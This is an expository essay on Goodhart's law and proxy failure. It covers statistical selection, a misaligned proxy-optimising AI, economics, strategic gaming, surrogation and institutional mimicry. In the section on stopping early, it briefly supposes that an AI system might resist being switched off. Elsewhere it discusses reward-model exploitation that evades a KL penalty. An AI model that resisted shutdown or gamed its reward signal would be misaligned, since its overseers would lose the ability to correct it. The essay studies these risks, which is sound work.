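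*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the calculation to normally distributed variables that may be correlated. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Among candidates who score above a high threshold m, the expected target approaches m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If luck is independent of ability and has a quarter of its variance, ability makes up 80% of a high score on average. The fraction doesn't depend on m, so as long as the variables are normally distributed, a proxy that helps under light pressure also helps under heavy pressure. The fraction is negative only if the proxy was negatively correlated with the target to begin with.

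The correlation between proxy and target does shrink, from 0.71 across all applicants to about 0.25 among the top thousandth, because their scores are nearly the same while their abilities still vary. Someone who examined only those people might conclude that the test was worthless, although it had selected them well. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

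Harm requires a different kind of error. In a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a text generator can give one of three answers to a question. Each answer's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious quality that nobody wants.

| Answer | How often the generator gives it | True acceptability | Spurious quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
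| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In the generator's ordinary output, higher-scoring answers tend to be better, and acceptability averages 0.74. Always choosing the highest-scoring answer selects answer 3 every time, which lowers average acceptability to 0.4.

We can also apply the pressure gradually by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(score/λ) and rescaling so that the three probabilities sum to 1. A smaller λ means more pressure. As pressure increases, average acceptability first rises to about 0.86, as answer 2 becomes rare, and then falls towards 0.4 as answer 3's probability approaches 1. Answer 3 scores only 0.02 higher than answer 1, so light pressure barely changes their relative probabilities.

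The same thing can happen without a single rogue option if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but become rarer only slowly as they get bigger. Suppose the basketball scout works from a list of heights, and the clerk who typed it occasionally put a stray digit in front. If the list is long enough, the greatest height on it will be a typing error, and that player's real height will probably be about average.

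Suppose a candidate's score is their target value plus an error, and they need a score above 10 to pass. If the errors are normally distributed, a candidate with a target of 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as one with a target of 0, because errors above 8 are that much more common than errors above 10. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, a power law, the better candidate is only about twice as likely to pass. With a threshold of 100, the better candidate is only 6% more likely to pass. As the threshold rises further under the power law, a higher target helps less and less, until the candidates who pass are no better than the rest.

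Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for errors that are independent of the target and have sufficiently heavier tails. As the proxy threshold rises, the expected target value of the cases above it returns to the population average. If the error is light-tailed enough and the target has no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay on the same contrast, advises against optimising too hard in the heavy-tailed case but recommends going "full speed ahead" in the light-tailed one.

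"Catastrophic" is a strong word for an outcome no worse than a random choice. In the essay, the word comes from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning system learns a new task and loses its skill at an old one, but doesn't become much worse than chance at the old task.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates how the expected target changes as selection on the proxy gets stricter. When the target and the proxy's error are both normally distributed, the expected target keeps rising. When the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result depends on how heavy the error's tails are. With exponential errors, whose tails are heavier than normal ones but lighter than a power law's, the expected target rises and then stays level. With power-law errors, it rises at first, then drops sharply and ends up back at 0.5, its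 average without selection.

During that drop, the proxy and the target are negatively correlated among the top scorers. A candidate with a low target value needs a bigger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, candidates who need a bigger error also tend to overshoot the threshold by more. With the 1/x³ errors and a threshold of 10, candidates who pass score 15 on average if their target value is 0 and 14.5 if it is 1.

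El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from cases like this. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the target, choosing anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. To choose the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. But the rule depends heavily on the distributions of the target and the error. When they also gave the target a power-law distribution, with a much thinner tail than the error's, selection became counterproductive only at about the top one in four million. When the target had the heavier tail, the proxy became more accurate as selection became stricter.

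All these results except Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula assume that the error is independent of the target. Without that assumption, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the target, but the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and selecting on the proxy drives the expected target down without limit. In a case from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mainly where the target is small, and selection pushes the target to its minimum of zero. For one version of their error distribution, doubling the threshold cuts the expected target to a quarter.

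Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues describe a normal target whose error is also normal, with a variance of 4, but only for candidates whose target lies between −1 and 1. Everyone else is measured perfectly. Very high scorers are then nearly all mediocre candidates with lucky errors, since a lucky error is far more common than a truly exceptional target. However hard we select, the expected target never gets far above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

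We know little about which kind of error real proxies have. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score a language model's answers, on tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. But other researchers have measured true performance falling in such systems, and Kwa and colleagues suspect the error depends on the target.

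A common safeguard is to penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour. Suppose the model starts giving an answer that scores a million once in every 100,000 replies, which adds 10 to its average score while the other 99,999 replies stay the same. The usual penalty, called KL divergence, depends on how rare the new behaviour was before. If the scores have a heavy tail, enormous scores were never very rare, so the penalty is tiny, whereas with a light tail it would be large enough to prevent the change. Developers can remove the heavy tail by capping the scores, but a capped score would misdirect a share-trading program, for example, because real profits and losses are heavy-tailed.

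Feedback may create large errors where none existed before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 algorithms that recommend content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The algorithm with the highest proxy score got 61,099 on the proxy but only 986 on true satisfaction, where the best available algorithm would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real recommender systems.

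### Features that compete for the same resources

A proxy measured without error can still do harm if it leaves something out. *Constructing Goodhart*, another online essay, uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The count is a good guide to how many machines to buy, since another machine makes more nails of the same size, but a bad guide to which mould to use, since a smaller mould raises the count by shrinking the nails.

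If the factory had started with an absurdly big mould, shrinking it would have improved both the number and the size of its products. But factories have usually already made the improvements that involve no trade-off, so raising one quantity means lowering another, a position economists call Pareto-optimal. If the factory had put too much weight on size, raising the count may still help for a while, but past some point it makes the output less valuable.

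*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of what happens when a proxy is pushed hard. It describes a state of the world as a list of features, all of which a person values. More of any feature is better but uses more resources, and total resource use can't exceed a fixed limit. Each feature also has a minimum level. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

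Their first theorem states that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if any omitted feature were higher, the machine could raise its score by lowering that feature a little and using the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

The paper applies the model to a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four values must sum to no more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each value at 5. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero, maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, for a total of about 14.1.

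Losing the unmentioned features may be worthwhile if they matter little, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition that the philosopher Sven Neth calls Compactness in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction ends up with something either infeasible or worse than the chosen level.

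Their second theorem states that Compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is potentially ruinous. With such a proxy, the machine will eventually push utility to or below any level we name, if some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough.

### Neth's objections and his two conditions

Neth's main example has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state within that limit has x and y both at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the machine maximises x alone. It ends with y at 0 and x at about 4.25, so utility is also about 4.25.

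Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. The model doesn't determine the machine's route, but one natural route is to raise x until the resources run out and then cut y. The table shows this route from two starting points.

| Start (x, y) | Utility at the start | When spare resources run out | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Compactness holds in both rows, yet in the second the machine slightly improves the world. Neth concludes that the condition is too weak to explain proxy failure. Under the theorem, the outcome *would* be terrible if y could fall far enough. If y could fall to −10, for instance, utility would end at about −5.7. In the example, y cannot fall below 0, which prevents the disaster.

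Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks every state in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The best state is unchanged, and the machine still ends up in the same corner. But if we set the level at 0, every feasible state now meets it, and the set of feasible states is unbounded, so Compactness fails. Proxy failure can surely occur even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth adds that some philosophers reject unbounded utility anyway, because it causes trouble for decisions under uncertainty.

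He proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state with the highest possible true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Minimal Balance holds in the example wherever the machine starts, because the best state has y at 3.32. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if the machine starts at (3, 3), since no feasible state with y at 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). When Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing.

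These conditions also require weaker assumptions about value. Compactness can depend on the numbers we assign to states, whereas Actual Balance depends only on how the states are ranked, and Minimal Balance depends only on which are best.

Neth measures the damage against two baselines. Optimizing the proxy leaves utility about 2.4 units below the best state, so measuring beauty as well would be worthwhile if doing so reduced utility by less than that. Relative to the starting state, utility falls by 1.75 from (3, 3) and rises by 0.25 from (2, 2).

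Once we accept the first theorem, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the theorem implies that the machine will remove a certain feature, and Actual Balance is the condition that losing that feature would be worse than the present. Neth defends the condition on the grounds that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A university department that counts publications could probably gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for a complete lack of significance. The argument from *Constructing Goodhart* supports him, since a system that people have already improved has more to lose than one in a random state.

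The first theorem also has demanding assumptions. Every feature must draw on the shared budget, and the machine must be able to move resources freely between features. The theorem describes only the machine's final state, which may take too long to reach to matter in practice. But it doesn't require the proxy to have any value in itself. If we care only about x, and the machine maximises y because the two have usually occurred together, it will drive x to its minimum.

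### Changing the proxy or stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as the world changes. They calculate each feature's *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from spending slightly more of the budget on it. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, y has four times the sensitivity of x, so resources should move from x to y. If the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features, and the machine holds all the others constant, the world converges on the best state the budget allows.

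Neth objects that this requires measuring any feature that might enter the proxy and its effect on true utility. People use proxies because they can't make these measurements. The machine must also avoid disturbing features that nobody is measuring, and the proof assumes Compactness. Using several proxies helps somewhat, but all of them may omit the same unmeasurable feature.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer a less demanding version. It requires that the proxy cover the features that matter most at present, that the machine sacrifice something only when doing so improves the proxy, and that it work slowly enough for people to react. These conditions guarantee some improvement, though not the best state. If the machine may waste resources, the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch it off immediately.

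Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is to maximise the best proxy available, stop as soon as true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. On the route in the table, someone who started at (3, 3) would stop at a true utility of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. Someone who started at (2, 2) would stop at 6. They would only need to notice whether utility was rising or falling, not measure it.

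Even stopping at the right time can be hard. The damage may appear long after the change that caused it. Utility may also fall because of a natural disaster or someone else's actions while pursuing the proxy is still doing good, in which case stopping would be a mistake. Institutions may have legal reasons to carry on, and an AI system might resist being switched off, although Neth thinks that problem is probably easier to solve than designing the ideal proxy for every situation.

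### Limiting the agent's capability

Another way to limit the pressure is to limit what the agent can do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare two useless AI agents. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, doing no damage. A highly capable robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the whole world into something nobody wants. They count a result as catastrophic if its expected value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

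Their first theorem shows that a proxy must convey at least D/p bits about the designer's wishes for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold. Here p is the highest chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and D grows as acceptable outcomes become harder to reach by luck. The designer in effect needs a list of about 1/p good outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable.

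How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose values run up to 1, the threshold is 0.5, pursuing a random goal achieves about 0.01, and p is one in a billion. The minimum is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger figures. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might have to include millions or billions of outcomes.

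The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of the others, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. People's preferences do carry over between similar cases, which could greatly reduce the requirement. Marklund and colleagues extended the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value. They argue that grouping won't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But they still treat the groups as independent, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

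A second result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns weaker agents. In the model, limited capability is a penalty for departing from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For any information limit, however small, some proxy within that limit does better than those policies at some level of optimisation pressure. The proof requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the uninformed policies differ in true value.

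In the three-answer example, too, moderate pressure improved the answers and extreme pressure made them worse. But the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It gives no method for finding them or estimating the gain, and it doesn't guarantee that a proxy already in use will work at any level. Both theorems also assume that the designer fixes the proxy in advance and that the proxy measures only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it works.

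Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance where more optimisation begins to do harm, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on it. They also make the stronger claim that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong pressure. The theorems about error don't establish that, because in them the outcome depends on the tails and on how the error relates to the target, and researchers have hardly begun to measure either. The uncertainty also makes it hard to set a limit that prevents the harm without giving up safe gains.

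## How people and institutions break the signs they are judged by

When the employer hired on a test score, the applicants did nothing in response to the test. Real applicants find out what earns a high score and buy practice papers, and some learn something useful in the process. Once people react to a measure or come to depend on it, it can fail in ways that selection alone doesn't cause.

Writers on Goodhart's law often fail to distinguish four ways a measure can become unreliable. People may change their expectations without meaning to influence the measure, or they may game it. Those who use the measure may forget that it stood for something else. An organisation may copy the appearance of a successful one without acquiring its abilities.

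### Changed expectations

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips plotted almost a century of British data and found that wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for prices in the United States. They estimated that stable prices would go with unemployment of 5% to 6%, and that lowering unemployment to 3% might mean inflation of 4% to 5% a year. They warned that the curve could shift, but many people read it as a menu of choices for governments.

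In the late 1960s, while the curve still fitted the data fairly well, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps separately predicted that it would stop holding if a government tried this. In Friedman's version, the authorities start to push up spending after a period of stable prices. Employers see their selling prices rise and offer somewhat higher wages to attract workers. The workers still have the old prices in mind and take this for a real increase, so more of them accept jobs. But prices have risen more than wages, which makes labour cheaper for employers, and unemployment falls.

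Then the workers notice that prices have risen and ask for wages that make up for it. Unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, but everybody now expects inflation. Phelps reached a similar conclusion by considering firms that set wages according to what they expect other firms to pay.

A simple version of the theory is π = πᵉ − b(u − u*), where π is inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expect, u unemployment, u* its natural rate and b a positive number. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, b is 1 and people expect whatever inflation they saw last year. Starting from stable prices, a government that holds unemployment at 3% gets inflation of 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and 6% in the third. Someone who looked only at the first year would think that 3% unemployment came with 2% inflation.

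In 1969 American unemployment was 3.5% and consumer prices rose by about 5.5%. In 1975 both figures were higher, at 8.5% and about 9%. The oil shock of 1973–74 makes this an imperfect test, but Friedman and Phelps had predicted beforehand which way the Phillips curve would move, based on their account of how wages are set.

Robert Lucas turned the point into a general objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists at the time judged proposed policies using models estimated from past data. Such a model has the form yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ), where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is chance and θ stands for the estimated numbers. The method works if θ stays the same when x changes. But θ summarises how people decide what to buy, build and charge, and those decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. θ is therefore a function θ(λ) of the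 rule λ that the government follows, and data gathered under one rule don't show its value under another.

Lucas applied this to the Phillips curve by considering producers who see the price of their own goods before they know how prices in general have changed. A baker, for example, might expect 2% inflation and find that the price of bread has risen by 4%. She should bake more if people want more bread, but not if all prices have risen. Suppose she has learned from experience to attribute half of any surprise to demand for bread, and other producers do the same for their own goods. Output then rises half a percent above normal for each point of inflation above 2%, so in the records, output is 1% above normal in years of 4% inflation.

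A government that delivers 4% inflation every year gets the extra output only until producers expect 4%. After that the gain is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. The slope can change as well. The baker should attribute a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of a surprise to bread, where τ² is the variance of price changes specific to her trade and σ² is the variance of general inflation. The share is a half when the two variances are equal. If erratic policy makes σ² three times as large as τ², the share falls to a quarter, and the effect of surprise inflation on output halves.

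Nobody in this story is cheating, so audits and penalties would not restore the old pattern. The baker earns nothing by making inflation look high or low, and is only trying to read her own prices correctly. The problem is famous, but its practical importance is less clear. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature and found almost no work that demonstrated it empirically.

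### Gaming and improvement

After an Indonesian census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites this as an attempt to look poorer to officials who allocate aid. The answers became less accurate, while people's wealth stayed the same.

Computer scientists call the study of such behaviour *strategic classification*. An institution uses a rule f to sort or score people by their features x, such as their possessions or employment history. People who know the rule can change their features by a, at a cost c(a; x). The standard model assumes that they choose the change that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x). *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that the model also usually assumes that changing the features doesn't change the true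 outcome. That assumption fits a borrower who conceals a debt, but paying off a debt can change how likely the borrower is to repay a new loan.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop this assumption. They define the improvement from a rule as the average true outcome after people respond to it, minus the average before. The rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. The company could have the same data whether contributing makes people better engineers or good engineers merely happen to contribute more. In the first case, the rule improves its applicants. In the second, applicants contribute more without becoming better engineers, and contributions become a less reliable sign of skill.

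Miller and colleagues show that knowing whether a rule rewards causes of the target isn't enough to tell whether the rule is safe or useless. Suppose study improves skill and skill leads to contributions, but contributing has no effect on skill. The company rewards only contributions, giving one point of benefit per unit. Let s be the change in an applicant's study and z the change in contributions, and let the effort of making both changes, measured in the same points, be s² − sz + z²/2. The −sz term means that study makes contributing easier. The applicant does best with s = 1 and z = 2, so skill goes up by one unit even though the company rewarded only an effect of skill.

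If the sign is positive instead, so that study and contributions compete for the applicant's time, the best response is s = −1 and z = 2. The company sees the same rise in contributions, but skill falls by one unit. So to predict what a rule will do, we need to know which changes people find easy to make together, as well as what causes what.

Their main theorem concerns a designer of incentives who always succeeds. We give this designer statistics on the features and the outcome, and a description of what changes cost. The designer either returns a rule that improves the outcome on average or correctly reports that no such rule exists. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with access to such a designer could use it to work out the direction of causation:

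1. Start with a map that shows which variables have a direct causal link, but not which way each link runs.
2. Pick a linked pair, A and B. Tell the designer that B is the outcome to improve, and set the costs so that people can change A freely and would never find it worthwhile to change anything else.
3. If A causes B, some reward for changing A will raise B, so the designer returns a rule.
4. If B causes A, no change to A can affect B, so the designer reports failure.
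5. Repeat this once for every link.

Correlations alone generally can't reveal these causal directions, so the designer must have started with causal knowledge or acquired it along the way, for example by experiment. The proof assumes that whenever A causes B, some change to A raises B on average. This assumption can fail if A makes B more variable without changing its mean.

The theorem concerns a designer who gets every case right, so an employer may still stumble on one scheme that works. Miller and colleagues also say that theirs is not a hardness result, since a designer can do the causal work, but they think people who skip it are unlikely to succeed. For instance, they cite evidence suggesting that rewards for punctuality lower productivity, even though such rewards sound like a way to raise it.

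### Phone users in Nairobi

Most work on strategic classification is theoretical. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe what they believe is the first field test of a decision rule trained to expect gaming. They modelled the test on Kenyan apps that use records of people's phone use to decide whom to give small loans. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. According to one news report, a fraudster spent several months with 30 SIM cards working out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

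Financial rules prevented the researchers from lending to participants, so they paid them for resembling a certain type of person instead. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi who owned smartphones and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery charging. Each week the app gave every participant a randomly chosen challenge. In control weeks, participants had nothing to do. "Simple" challenges paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. "Complex" challenges paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as, for example, a high earner.

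Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later received an offer for it with the formula hidden.

The simple challenges showed how easily people could change each behaviour. The number of texts they sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours, although the estimate for texts was imprecise. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change behaviour as one at the 10th.

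Gaming makes a prediction less accurate mainly because some people do it more than others. If everyone sends 50 extra texts, a lender's rule can subtract 50 and rank people as before, though they have all wasted some effort. If some people send 100 extra and others send none, the number of texts partly measures how willing people are to send texts for money. Gaming can even make the prediction more accurate if the people the lender wants find it easiest, because the extra texts then help identify them.

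The researchers compared two ways of choosing a rule. The standard method fitted a rule to behaviour from the control weeks. The "strategy-robust" method predicted how each person would respond to different rewards, then chose the rewards that would predict best after that response. For income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents per outgoing call and 0.065 cents per text received, and deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent by about three quarters, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which people found harder to manipulate.

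The table shows how far payments typically were from what participants' real characteristics called for, over all the complex challenges.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% increase for the robust rule, which matches an increase measured from $3.78, the standard rule's error when it was secret. Measured from the robust rule's own secret error of $3.71, the increase is 11%. Earlier versions of the study give different figures. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, the July 2023 version, put the losses at 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the robust rule. The robust rule did better in every version, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, and on the income challenge alone the two rules'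 results were too close to tell apart.

Participants seem to have needed to know the formula to game it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded when participants didn't know it, compared with 75.4% when they did. Most of these estimates are individually imprecise. The experiment also gave people little opportunity to work out the formula by trial and error, whereas the man with 30 SIM cards had months to do so.

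Lenders often respond to gaming by retraining the rule on recent data. In a simulation designed to show how badly this can go, the standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the manipulated data cut the error in use to 1,491, but the next retraining raised it to 4,215, and the one after that lowered it to 1,488. Each round of training assumed that people would go on behaving as they had under the previous rule, so the rule kept alternating between relying heavily on an easily faked behaviour and almost ignoring it. The robust rule had a much higher error than the standard rule on the training data, at 7.27, but its error in use was only 6.86.

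This is gaming in the strict sense, because making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income. The stakes were also low, with average payouts below $4 a week, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' incomes to begin with.

### When users mistake the measure for the goal

In the sociologist Robert Jackall's book *Moral Mazes*, managers at a firm he calls Covenant Corporation describe a plant that produced a useful by-product at no extra cost. The firm treated stored by-products as inventory, which counted against a manager at the end of the financial year, so the managers threw the material away. Two months later a shortage tripled its price, and they had to buy it from competitors. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation* retells the story as an example of how perverse a substitute for the real goal can become.

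The managers may have knowingly wasted money to protect their figures, which would be gaming. Or they may have come to equate low inventory with good management, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. The two look the same from outside as long as the rewards are in place. To tell them apart, we would have to know what the managers would have done if nobody had been scoring them.

In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation through experiments in which participants played managers. Participants whose pay depended on a single measure of the firm's strategy were more inclined to treat the measure as if it were the strategy. Paying them on several measures of the same strategic aim reduced the effect. A likely reason is that people easily substitute one number for an idea such as "good service", but when they see three numbers that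 sometimes conflict, they are reminded that none of the numbers is the idea itself. Using several measures may therefore help managers think more clearly, but all the measures can still omit the same thing.

In a second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found less surrogation among participants who had helped choose the strategy. Presumably, people who helped choose an aim know more about why the firm wants it, and so notice sooner when the measure stops tracking the aim.

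Later work extended these findings more than it repeated the original experiments. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that people distorted their work less, and surrogated less, when they could explain their results in words as well as report a number. Paul Black and colleagues, in *Surrogation Fundamentals* (2022), found that measurement was enough to cause surrogation, even with no pay attached. If that is right, removing bonuses would weaken surrogation but not eliminate it.

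The experiments involve short tasks in invented companies, and a small group of accounting researchers did much of the work. The results give good reason to think that the confusion is real and that pay makes it worse. They don't show how much it harms actual firms, where managers have years to internalize a measure but also to notice when it fails.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes something similar in people's private lives, which he calls *value capture*. Someone starts with rich and subtle values, encounters a simplified, often numerical version of them, and lets it replace them. A researcher might take up a subject out of curiosity and end up caring about citation counts. *The Inexact Sciences* distinguishes value capture, which changes what people want as well as how they behave, from Goodhart's law, which describes the system from outside and requires only that their behaviour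 changes.

### Form without function

In 1974 the physicist Richard Feynman told students about islanders who had seen aircraft bring goods during the Second World War and wanted the planes to return. They built runways and a wooden hut for a controller, who wore wooden headphones, but no planes landed. Anthropologists regard this as a crude picture of the Pacific movements that outsiders called cargo cults. Feynman used the story to describe research that has every outward feature of science but lacks the honesty that makes science work.

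In *Building State Capability* (2017) and earlier papers, Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a comparable problem in the governments of poor countries, which they call *isomorphic mimicry*. "Isomorphic" comes from the sociology of organisations and "mimicry" from biology, where a harmless snake may gain protection from having the colours of a venomous one. In their account, a ministry adopts the laws, agencies and procedures of countries whose governments function well. Foreign donors can easily check that a procurement law exists, but finding out whether officials follow it is much harder, so the ministry gets money and legitimacy either way.

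The problem persists because a government that can earn approval by passing laws has less reason to attempt the slower work of building an organisation able to apply them. Reformers may also give a new agency tasks that would strain a mature one, and it then fails at all of them, including some it could have learned to do. Andrews and his co-authors recommend starting from a specific problem that local people want to solve, trying small changes and judging them by whether that problem gets smaller.

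A procedure can stay in place after it has stopped working. In the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India, government nurses were often absent from rural health centres. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster used an experiment to evaluate a scheme in which a charity recorded the nurses' attendance and the government agreed to punish the worst absentees. The scheme worked extremely well at first, but after a few months the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which they had permission to be elsewhere. Eighteen months after the scheme began, it had no effect on attendance.

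This supports part of the theory of isomorphic mimicry. The same kind of monitoring changed attendance while the administration enforced it, and stopped doing so when the administration undermined it. An inspector who checked only that a monitoring system existed would have missed the difference. But the Udaipur scheme worked at first, and nothing in its history shows that officials set it up to impress donors. The claim that donors' rewards sustain institutions that don't function needs other evidence. Most of that evidence comes from comparing countries' laws with their practice, where many other things also vary.

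An inspector may accept the outward form partly because of *attribute substitution*, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick (2002) described. People who have to judge something hard to assess instead judge something related that comes to mind more easily, often without noticing the switch. A visitor asked whether a country has an effective anti-corruption agency may instead answer whether it has an agency with an office, a director and a statute.

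In one survey, students rated their happiness and reported how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost uncorrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66, apparently because students had their dates in mind and used them to judge their lives as a whole. A later meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi (2005) found that question order usually has a much smaller effect on such ratings, so this result is extreme.

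The same step can mislead experts who have plenty of data. The Inexact Sciences quotes the counterinsurgency specialist David Kilcullen, who observed that violence in Afghanistan was high in contested districts and low in districts that either side controlled. An officer who judged whether the government held a district by how peaceful it was could mistake an enemy stronghold for one the government held.

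Choi, Hecht and Tayler drew on attribute substitution to explain surrogation in their managers. It may plausibly explain the donors' behavior too, but that is conjecture. An aid official may understand exactly what a new agency lacks and approve it anyway, because the form only requires that the agency exist.

### Whether there is one mechanism

The cobra bounty may be only a legend, but something similar happened in Hanoi in 1902. French officials who feared the plague paid one cent for each rat's tail. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents began to farm rats. When the programme ended, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the city had more rats than ever.

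John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, open with this story and argue that it has the same mechanism as Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, the Lucas critique and many cases in biology. In their terms, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. They say pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever the agents gain or lose by the proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal, such as farming rats.

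A proxy can fail without anyone intending it. John and colleagues describe dopamine signals as the brain's proxy for the value of an action. Many addictive drugs raise these signals directly, so the brain strengthens the habit of taking them regardless of their effect on the person's health. Both conditions hold here, even though no part of the brain is trying to trick another.

John and colleagues allow that a proxy may survive pressure. Grades may still rank pupils correctly after schools inflate them. An animal's signal may depend so directly on its health that it can't be faked. Competition can also discipline the regulator, since a firm that rewards the wrong things may go out of business, while a public body may continue for decades. John and colleagues suspect that more complex systems offer more ways for the proxy to diverge from the goal, but say this hypothesis still needs rigorous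 testing.

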